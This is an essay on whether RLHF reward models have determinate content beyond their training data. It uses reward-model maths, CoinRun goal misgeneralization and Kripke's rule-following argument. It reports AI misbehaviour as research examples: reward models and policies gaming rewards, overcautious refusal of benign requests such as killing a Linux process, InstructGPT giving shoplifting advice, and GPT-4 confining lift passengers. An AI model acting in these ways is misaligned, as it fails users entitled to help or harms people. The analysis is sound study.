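# Whether Learned Reward Models Have Determinate Evaluative Content Across Contexts

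## What a reward model learns and what the question about its content is

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system. Developers train it to agree with judgements, from people or other AI systems, about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train a chatbot or a software agent. The method became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, after the release of ChatGPT. Developers usually say that a reward model scores something like "helpfulness" or "harmlessness". These are evaluative words, which rate a thing as well as describe it. Using them sounds like making a claim about what the scores measure, and that claim could be true of the conversations in the training data but false or meaningless everywhere else.

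### From a judge's choice to a score

A reward model learns from a set of prompts with two responses to each. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one such set. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and picked one. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with a piece of text and picked the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. A reward model for harmlessness is trained to score that response lower. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic did not define helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers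 wrote that for the most part they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The data are old by the field's standards but still in use. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026.

Developers build the network from an ordinary language model. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear layer turns the final hidden state (the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the text) into a single number. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, began as a language model with 72 billion parameters. Some newer reward models write a critique first and derive a score from it (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). The score of response y to prompt x is r(x,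 y). The network receives only x and y, so the asker's job or purpose can't affect the score unless the text reveals it.

No judge supplies the number itself. Developers get it by way of the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about choices that dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge picks one response over another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

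If y₁ scores 2 points above y₂, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so judges should pick y₁ in roughly 88 of 100 such pairs. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, where y_c is the response that the judge chose and y_r the one that the judge rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With the same gap of 2 points, the loss is about 0.13 if the judge picked y₁ and about 2.13 if the judge picked y₂. The unexpected choice therefore changes the network's parameters much more.

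The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 101. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score has no probabilistic meaning. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no safety filter therefore has to add a calibration step. Each comparison is also between responses to the same prompt, which leaves open how scores for different prompts relate.

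Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps predict choices at the rate the formula gives, and found a very close match for models trained only on helpfulness data. So one fairly uncontroversial meaning of a score gap is that, on familiar material, it predicts how often this pool of judges would pick one response over the other. Calling the score a measure of harmlessness is a much stronger claim, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

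### What happens when another model trains on the score

In the next stage a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The field calls the language model in this role the policy. To keep the policy from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty, so that it maximises

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

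on average. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works out what this implies for an ideal optimiser: if some flaw in the data widens the reward gap between two responses by Δr, their relative odds change by a factor of exp(Δr/λ). With λ at 0.1, a single undeserved point multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Real training falls short of the ideal, but small errors in the reward can plainly turn into large changes in behaviour.

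The same pressure moves the policy away from the texts that judges compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on the starting model's responses has to score a policy whose responses differ more and more from them as training goes on. Whatever scores highly becomes common, whether or not anyone wanted it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an earlier demonstration in Atari games, where a new player was trained against a finished, frozen reward model. The player's score from the reward model climbed while its score in the actual game collapsed. Bai and colleagues vouch for their own scores only on text that resembles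 the training data. But RLHF by its nature produces other text, so the question of what the score means on unfamiliar text concerns the reward model's normal use.

### Predicates, properties and contexts

In philosophy, a predicate is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, such as "red" or "harmless". "Harmless" is an evaluative predicate because it also rates what it describes. A predicate's extension is everything, actual or possible, to which it correctly applies. A property is the feature that makes the predicate apply.

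Possible cases matter because different properties can coincide in every observed case. Suppose that in each of 42,000 pairs, the less harmful response is also the one that declines the request. Being less harmful and declining are still different properties, because a response could decline and still do harm.

A context is the setting in which someone uses a response: who asks, why, and what follows from the answer. A single property can lead to different verdicts in different contexts. Chocolate is "poisonous to whoever eats it" when a dog is about to eat it but not when a person is, though the phrase means the same thing in both cases. Likewise, a reward model might score a table of drug doses high in a hospital and low in a chat with someone in crisis, and one property could account for both scores.

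A model has determinate content if something settles, for new cases as well as old, whether the predicate applies. A score alone does not settle this, because a reward model returns a number for anything. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten openly available reward models scored every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word, word fragment or other short string) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens, including bits of computer code and several kinds of blank space, all of which received scores. A blank space's score does not show that it has a degree of greatness, or that the models represent it as having one.

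### The judges, the training process and the network

"What the model was trained to score" can refer to what the judges meant, what the training process rewarded, or what the finished network represents. The Anthropic data show how these can differ. The researchers told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. The workers did little fact-checking and often picked responses with web addresses that didn't work. Presumably they still meant "helpful and honest" when they clicked, but the training process rewarded agreement with their clicks, including those for responses with dead links. The clicks don't determine what the network came to represent, since many internal features could produce agreement with them.

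Reward models can differ even when the judges and the data are the same. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scores depend on the underlying language model even when the preference data and the fine-tuning process are identical. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data. They diverged on unfamiliar data, where two models from separate pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. No account of what the judges meant would explain these differences.

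Christian and colleagues point out that developers write the guidelines and crowdworkers interpret them, so the resulting judgments may reflect a developer's meaning and several workers' meanings. On a sample of Anthropic's comparisons, the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

### Four answers, and one model in three new places

Developers might train a reward model for harmlessness in consumer chat, using data much like Anthropic's. In that data, people ask for insults or burglary tips, and the better response is usually a refusal. A company might then use the model outside consumer chat.

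A nurse asks a hospital's assistant for the highest safe dose of a painkiller for a patient with failing kidneys. One response gives the dose and explains what to monitor, while the other declines and recommends a doctor. A novelist asks for a scene in which a poisoner talks with her victim over dinner. One response is a chilling scene with no usable chemistry, and the other declines. A software agent told to free disk space is about to delete a folder that holds the only copy of a firm's records. It can run the command with a courteous note, or stop and ask.

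There are four possible answers to the question of what the model scores in these places, and each leads to different expectations.

| What the model scores | Nurse | Novel | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One property, the intended one | The dose scores at least as high as the refusal | The scene scores about as high as the refusal | Stopping to ask scores higher |
| One property, an unintended one (here, "declines the request") | The refusal scores higher | The refusal scores higher | Stopping to ask scores higher, because it resembles a refusal |
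| Different properties in different contexts (for example) | The score follows medical caution | The score follows how graphic the prose is | The score follows the courtesy of the note, so deletion wins |
| No settled property | A score appears, but nothing makes it a correct or incorrect use of "harmless" | The same | The same |

Some real reward models behave like the refusal detector in the table. Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models on only the harmlessness half of the Anthropic data and tested them on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. The models ranked the refusal first about 99% of the time when refusing was right, but ranked the answer first only about 6% of the time when answering was right. They came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and were far smaller than commercial models, so the results show that this failure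 can happen, but not how often it happens in larger models. The models may have learned to favor either responses that decline the request or responses that contain no alarming words. Lambert recalls a chatbot that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (that is, stop a running program) and objected to harming it "or any other living being", though he attributes such episodes to data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training.

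In the agent's case, the refusal detector gives the right verdict by luck. Correct verdicts in one new context are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the intended property, and a test has to include cases where the candidate properties imply different verdicts.

A uniform property has to be something that everything the predicate applies to shares. A model with different properties in different contexts therefore doesn't have a single uniform property just because they can be listed together, as in "cautious in medicine, or restrained in fiction, or polite in software". If such a list were enough, any pattern of scores would count as a single property.

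The "at least" in the nurse's cell hides an ambiguity in "harmless". The word may have meant that the response contains nothing harmful, or that nobody comes to harm through the response, including through what it withholds. A refusal to give burglary tips is harmless on both readings, so consumer chat seldom separates them. The readings differ on the ward, because a nurse without the figure may give the wrong dose. A written rubric can specify which reading applies, as the one in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does by having the judge rate every refusal as delivering no harm, but clicks on pairs of chat responses include no such rule. If nothing in the judges' thinking, the training process or the network favours one reading over the other, then there is no settled property that the model is scoring in the nurse's case, however firm its score.

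### How indeterminate differs from wrong, vague and uncertain

A reward model's score can be wrong only relative to some standard. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant says it doesn't know, and the other response is polished but gives false numbers of electors. Their model scored the polished response much higher. The model may have represented helpfulness and honesty and scored this case wrongly. Or it may have represented something like "sounds thorough", in which case the score was correct by the model's standard, but the developers wanted a different standard. Both explanations assume that the model represents a determinate property. If its content is indeterminate, the developers can still say that the score is bad for their purposes, but not that the model misapplied its own standard.

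Vagueness concerns borderline cases. The poisoner's scene could sit on the border of "harmful" because it is slightly too informative about the poison, and everyone would agree that more detail makes it worse and less makes it better. The trouble in the nurse's case lies elsewhere. The two readings of "harmless" disagree about whether withheld help counts at all, and they go on disagreeing when the consequences for the patient are drastic and nothing about the case is borderline. (Philosophers dispute whether vagueness is itself a kind of indeterminacy or a kind of ignorance. The contrast holds either way.)

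Uncertainty about a fact differs from indeterminacy, where there is no fact to know. If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that judges will choose each one, but its content can still be determinate. Researchers may also be uncertain which of the four answers is true of a given model. Discussions of RLHF tend to blend uncertainty with indeterminacy. For example, Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that preferences are uncertain because value is dynamic and indeterminate. But if value is indeterminate on some point, more polling won't resolve it, because there is no missing fact to find.

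*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) observes that many functions can fit the same training data equally well, and recommends spreading belief across them. This is sensible when the new setting has a right answer that more information would reveal. Developers could collect hospital comparisons and retrain the harmlessness model until it handled nurses' questions consistently. It is much less clear that this would show what the old model's scores had meant on the ward. The developers might instead have built a different model, with content that the old one lacked.

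## Ways of saying what a model was trained to reward

Suppose the nurse asks her question and the harmlessness model scores the refusal above the answer that gives the dose. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on its target property, the property that training was supposed to make it reward. People specify that target by pointing to the labels, the instructions that the judges followed, or what the developers wanted. In consumer chat these mostly imply the same ranking of responses, so nobody has to choose between them, but on the ward they can imply different rankings. The problem hardly arises for a video game whose reward a programmer wrote in code, so comparing the two cases is the easiest way to see it.

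### A reward written in code

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, and there is no other way to earn points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Each network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few layouts. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

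The player still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In the training levels, going to the far right had always earned the same points as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The researchers then trained more players, placing the coin at random in some share of the training levels. With a random coin in 2% of levels, players missed it far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that a player trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. Their original player scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it probably got its few points by bumping into coins on the way.

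Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's actor, which chooses moves, separately from its critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic is the nearest thing in the game to a reward model. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned something like "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall".

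Nobody disputes that the researchers rewarded neither of these. The program that awards the points has a rule about touching the coin. Because a reward written in code has a value in every state of the game, the rule applies to a coin in the middle of a level even if no player has ever encountered one there.

A reward function written in code has a value only in the states the code covers, though. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a player for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They say the player learned the wrong goal only if it was meant to collect lines and not gems. The training reward didn't determine which was meant, so they had to rely on what somebody intended. With reward models, it is normal to have to rely on intentions in this way.

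### Five candidates for the target

A reward model learns from a finite list of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made such a list for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. For pairs outside the list, there is nothing like the coin rule to determine which response should rank higher.

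The finished reward model is a piece of code that gives every text a score, so there is a fact about what the chatbot in the next stage was rewarded for. But those scores can't also be the standard for judging the reward model, because if its target were whatever score it gave, it could never make a mistake.

Something else has to extend the list to new cases. The table compares five candidates, assuming that the judges were crowdworkers like Anthropic's and the developers had consumer chat in mind.

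| What the target was | Nurse | Novel | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The labels actually given | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| The labels the judges would have given | Depends on who judges and what they can look up | Probably the refusal, because it contains nothing harmful | Stopping to ask, if the judges can see that the folder is the only copy |
| The meaning of the written instructions | Depends on whether withholding a dose counts as harm | Probably no preference, because neither response harms anyone | Depends on whether a firm's loss counts as harm |
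| The developers' intention | Possibly undecided | Probably no objection to the scene | Stopping to ask |
| The property that best explains the labels | The refusal, if that property is "declines the request" | The refusal, on the same condition | Stopping to ask, on the same condition |

The least speculative way to say what a model was trained to reward is to point to the labels it was given, since they changed the network's parameters. But the labels don't cover any of the three cases, and if they define the target, none of them can be wrong. A reward model that learned to reward the dead links in Anthropic's data would then have learned exactly what it was supposed to learn. When two labellers rank the same pair in opposite orders, as OpenAI's did in roughly a quarter of comparisons, the target would contain both orders.

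A natural way to extend the list is to ask what the judges would have picked if shown the nurse's question. On familiar material, the answer seems fairly stable. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, so the answer depended little on which labellers were asked.

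For hospital questions, the label a judge would have given depends on how one fills in the imagined situation. A crowdworker without medical training might pick the refusal, but might pick the dose if given a dosing manual and ten spare minutes. OpenAI also told its labellers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, so for some prompts the judges would have given no label at all. Imagined labels also include the judges' mistakes, so if a worker would have fallen for a confident but wrong dose, the wrong dose was the target. One can stipulate that the imagined judges are careful and well informed, but somebody then has to say what a careful judge would count as harm, which the labels were supposed to supply.

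Another objection is that a label nobody gave had no causal effect on the network. I don't think this rules out imagined labels as a standard, since an exam can fairly include questions that never came up in class. But it does mean imagined labels can't explain why the network turned out as it did.

The written instructions handle labelling errors better. If a company asks for honest responses, a click on a dead link is a mistake, however many workers make it. The instructions also apply to cases nobody has labelled. Anthropic's workers had little text to go by, but OpenAI's had detailed instructions. Suppose these had consisted of the definition that Ouyang and colleagues give of a harmless model, which "should not cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people or the environment". The novelist's scene would count as harmless. If the nurse guesses the dose and the patient suffers,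 that is physical harm, but it is debatable whether the refusal caused it. The deleted folder is a financial loss, which the definition doesn't mention.

OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty early in the project, when labellers marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Toxic text, for instance, may do harm in a public chatbot but be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. Labellers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Those questions are easier to apply to a new case, but they are no longer about harm, since the poisoner's scene contains violence whether or not it hurts anyone.

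Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluations reflected what they really cared about. This suggests using the developers' intention, rather than the instructions, to describe what the model was trained to reward.

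Developers can intend something about cases they never considered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. If two people agree on the sale of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 without mentioning hurricanes or rot, neither means that the buyer should pay for rotten peas. Similarly, the software agent's developers may never have thought about folders, but they would rightly say that they never wanted a system to destroy a firm's only records.

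The nurse's case may be different. Some of the developers might want the assistant to trust anyone who claims to be a nurse, others might not, and most might have no view. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, because designers can't foresee everything, specifying everything is impractical, and designers sometimes plan to fill in the details later. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did the last of these. They write that putting anything above helpfulness in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. When a contract has a gap, a court can supply the missing term from law and custom. If developers settle the nurse's case after the fact, it is hard to say whether they have discovered what they intended or decided it for the first time.

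The remaining candidate is the property that best explains the labels. This copes well with errors, since a few odd clicks can count as noise, and it reaches as far as the property does. The difficulty is with "best". If the best explanation is the simplest property that fits, then "declines the request" may beat "is less harmful" in Anthropic's kind of data, and the refusal detector learned its target perfectly. CoinRun shows why that is an uncomfortable result. "Go right" fits the training rewards as well as "get the coin" does, and it still isn't what the programmers rewarded. One can reply that an explanation of the clicks should cite what moved the judges, who presumably cared about harm and would have clicked differently had refusing been the harmful option. That reply relies on labels that the judges never gave, so it brings back the earlier problems. (Philosophers who study what gives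 a representation its content disagree about whether such facts can do the job.)

### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

The choice of target matters for a distinction alignment researchers often draw between misbehavior caused by a wrong reward and goal misgeneralization, in which the reward was right but the system learned a different goal, as in CoinRun.

Shah and colleagues define this without assuming that the system has desires or even an internal representation of a goal. Training chooses a function f_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, using a scoring function s that rates f_θ on the training data. Two settings of θ can both score well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a new setting if three conditions hold:

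- The system is capable of the intended goal there, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that one can view it as performing that other task well.

The intended goal is the one "given by scoring function s". This definition assumes that s also assigns scores in the new setting. In CoinRun, the code determines those scores. For a reward model, s measures agreement with labels, and there are no hospital labels until someone produces them or says what they would have been. Langosco and colleagues make the same assumption in their notation, where the reward R assigns a number to every possible transition between states. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* also makes this assumption when it sorts failures by whether the behaviour gets high or low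 reward "according to the original reward function".

In one of Shah and colleagues' own examples, it is unclear what training rewarded. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" fitted the training equally well. On that account, the model learned the wrong goal. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might well have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. In that case, the model did what training rewarded, and the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed, in a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, that the labels on such questions were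 noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues conclude that the matter is unclear and call the case only a "possible example".

OpenAI's records of the rankings would help, but might not be enough. If the labels on harmful questions were few and contradictory, they don't settle whether the shoplifting advice should have been rewarded. The labellers would probably have rewarded it under the training instructions and penalised it under the evaluation instructions. If the target was what the developers really cared about, both the advice and the instruction to put helpfulness first were failures. People who agree on every fact about the labels and the network could still disagree about which kind of failure this was, because they have different targets in mind.

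Another approach is to avoid hypothetical labels and look only at the feedback that training actually gave. *Reward Function Design*, a set of notes on choosing rewards, takes roughly this approach, describing a wrong reward as one given for behaviour "immediately contrary to what the programmer was going for". This description works for the boat in a racing game that earned points by circling instead of finishing, but it is less helpful for InstructGPT, because the programmers had put off deciding what they wanted when a user's request was harmful.

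Part of the dispute has a definite answer. InstructGPT was trained on the scores of a separate reward model with 6 billion parameters, and anyone with access to that model could use it to score the shoplifting advice and a refusal. The chatbot was doing what it had been rewarded for if the advice scored higher, and had picked up another goal if the refusal did. Neither result would show whether the reward model had scored the two responses correctly.

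### Constitutions and rubrics

Developers increasingly write down the standards they want a model to meet and have a language model apply them. A constitution is a list of general principles for a model's behaviour. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, often for a particular task. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, works. A model answers potentially harmful prompts, a copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly drawn principle, and the model revises the answer. A new model then trains on the revisions. In a second phase, that model writes pairs of responses, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and those picks replace human choices in reinforcement learning.

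A written principle can cover cases that no crowdworker saw. Developers who want the nurse to get her answer can write that withholding dosage information from a clinician counts as harm. The judge model was also trained on medical, literary and technical writing that uses "harmful", so it has far more evidence of what the word means than a reward model that learned it from pairs of chat responses. Using written principles is therefore better than relying on crowdworkers' clicks, at least when the developers have foreseen the kind of case that comes up.

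It doesn't always produce a single target, however. If the judge model's picks train a separate reward model, that model again learns from a finite list of labels. Drawing principles at random adds a complication. Suppose that the judge picks the dose under 70% of the principles, perhaps those about being helpful, and the refusal under the other 30%, perhaps those about caution. A reward model that fits these picks with the Bradley–Terry formula will separate the two responses by

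$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

points in favour of the dose. The gap reflects the share of principles that favour the dose, which isn't something that any of the principles mentions.

Developers can also use the judge model's verdict as the reward. Then, as in CoinRun, there is a fact about what the policy was rewarded for in every case the judge can read. It is the verdict this judge returns with this prompt, or the average verdict if verdicts vary between runs. Whether the policy was rewarded for the property named in the rubric depends on how the judge interprets the rubric's wording.

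He and colleagues tested how much those readings vary. They turned 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into rules, and asked five openly available language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

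These figures probably overstate the problem for Constitutional AI. One dissenting model out of five counts as disagreement. The original principles are also used to choose the better of two responses, while the rewritten rules are used to judge whether a single response complies, and it is hard to say, for example, whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Disagreement also does not show that a rule has no correct reading, since some of the models may have misread it.

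Another of their tests bears more directly on "harm", which a judge can take to mean only physical harm or to include emotional and reputational harm. He and colleagues told each model to read the rules narrowly, then broadly, and picked out the conversations where this reversed its verdict. They then checked which reading matched the verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models favoured broad readings overall, but most favoured the narrow reading of a rule about avoiding "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm".

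Even a single judge model can apply the same text in two ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models' verdicts when they apply a set of rules all at once are inconsistent with their verdicts when they apply the rules one by one. The paper proposes changing the prompt, training the models further and amending the rules to reduce the inconsistency, but none of these eliminates it. If a judge approves the dose when it applies the rubric's rules one by one but rejects it when it applies them together, the developers have to say which procedure expresses the target, and the rubric may not specify which.

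More detailed wording helps with some of this. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", so a robot can break the law by failing to help. He et al. gave GPT-4 Asimov's laws and the job of running a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked more harm than good. The inaction clause required GPT-4 to protect the couple from infection, but it didn't specify how to weigh that harm against the harm of confining them.

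He and colleagues borrow two remedies from law. The first is to tell the judge models which method of interpretation to use, such as sticking closely to the text or following its purpose. They tried 12 methods on the five most disputed rules, and disagreement was highest, or close to it, when they specified no method. The second is to keep rewriting a rule until different methods of interpretation lead to similar verdicts. Both remedies made verdicts more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and rewriting a rule may change its meaning rather than clarify it.

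A judge model's confidence can hide that it has made such a choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses American judges who have consulted language models about the meaning of words. One asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, and another asked about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The paper objects that a model can settle on one reading of a contested word and present it as a fact about usage. In court, the other side can at least contest the reading, and a ruling can bind later cases. A judge model that scores millions of responses during training may settle the nurse's case inconsistently, without anyone noticing that it was open to more than one reading.

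The meaning of "harm" in the rubric determines whether the judge model's reading can be *correct* and not merely consistent. People and language models both learned that word from a finite number of uses, and few of those uses involved a nurse asking a chatbot about painkillers.

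## Arguments about what fixes the content of a learned classifier

A finite list of uses always fits more than one meaning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard illustration in the mid-1950s with an invented word, "grue". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines it as "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter". Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green seems to be equally good evidence that they are all grue, although the two claims lead to different predictions for 2030.

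Goodman argued that whether a colour word seems contrived depends on which words one starts with. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue until 2030, green thereafter) would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so green would seem contrived to them. He concluded that the only thing favouring "green" is that it is entrenched, meaning that we have long used it to classify things. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), that history of use might be an accident.

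The same puzzle arises for neural networks. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs that never have a yellow pixel in the top left corner. These photographs fit both the ordinary rule and a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* points out that the classic theorems about machine learning can't explain why, because they only cover new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

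Suppose the developers of the harmlessness model have their 42,000 labelled comparisons and ten unlabelled pairs of responses from a hospital. Each of the ten pairs could go either way, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them, all consistent with the existing labels. With twenty pairs there are more than a million. Number series can also be continued in many ways. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) continues the series 2, 4, 8 with 16 (by doubling), with 10 (by adding 2 and 4 alternately) and with 7,004 (by a cubic polynomial). For any fourth number, some polynomial produces 2, 4, 8 and then that number. In both cases, whatever picks out one continuation has to come from outside the list.

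### Plus and quus

Goodman was asking what the evidence supports. In 1982, Saul Kripke used a similar construction, which he found in Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, to ask what makes it true that a word means one thing and not another. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, a doctoral thesis on modern replies to Kripke, sets out the argument. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

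$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past sums fit both functions. She might say that she adds by putting two heaps of pebbles together and counting them. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting for small heaps and gives 5 for large ones. If she says that she intended to add, the sceptic asks what made it an intention to add rather than to "quadd". The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but claims that no fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that accords with what she meant.

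Someone who answers 125 to "68 + 57" might point out that she was disposed to give that answer long before anyone asked. Kripke's best-known objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions fixed meaning, someone who regularly forgets to carry would mean a strange function by "plus", one for which her answers are right. The sceptic wanted to know which answer she should give, and being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the right one.

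Papic concludes from this that a theory of content has to give representations the right extensions, explain how a use can be incorrect, and do both without assuming content at the start. None of the theories she examines meets these three requirements. She doesn't conclude that nothing means anything, since an argument for that would need meaningful words. She reads Kripke as showing that nobody had answered the question, which leaves open whether someone could.

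A quus-like rival to "harmful" is easy to invent. Call a response "quarmful" if it is harmful and occurs in consumer chat, or if it occurs anywhere else and is over 100 words long. The Anthropic labels fit both properties equally well, so they don't settle which one the model's score measures. They don't settle which one the crowdworkers meant by "harmful" either, so if the sceptic is right, the meaning of the judges' own word is as indeterminate as that of the score. In practice, no developer worries about quarmfulness. "Declines the request" is a much more serious rival because it is an ordinary property, and Tanwar and Atanasova's small models behaved as if they had learned something like it. A reply to the sceptic will therefore help with reward models only if it addresses refusal as well as quarmfulness.

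### Dispositions and causes

Suppose the developers turn the harmlessness model into a classifier by treating any score below a cut-off as a verdict of "harmful". Unlike with Kripke's adder, anyone can run the network on the ten hospital pairs and find out which of the 1,024 completions it gives. If the model's content is just whatever verdicts it is disposed to give, that content is fully determinate, but the model can't make a mistake. For example, if it classifies an explanation of how to kill a Linux process as "harmful", the explanation is harmful in the model's sense.

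One way to allow for mistakes is to count only the dispositions a model shows in good conditions, for example on text that resembles its training data. Its verdicts on other text could then be wrong, but this doesn't determine which of them are. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) raises this problem for language models. A model's learned probabilities apply to new text only if that text follows the same patterns as the training text, and a sceptic can ask what justifies assuming that it does.

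According to causal theories, roughly, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, in the way that smoke indicates fire. The philosopher Jerry Fodor identified the main difficulty, the disjunction problem. Harmful responses cause the verdict "harmful", but so do harmless ones that contain alarming words. The verdict then means "harmful *or merely sounds harmful*", so the model is once again correct about the Linux explanation, which sounds harmful. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports wide agreement that causal and informational links aren't enough by themselves to explain content.

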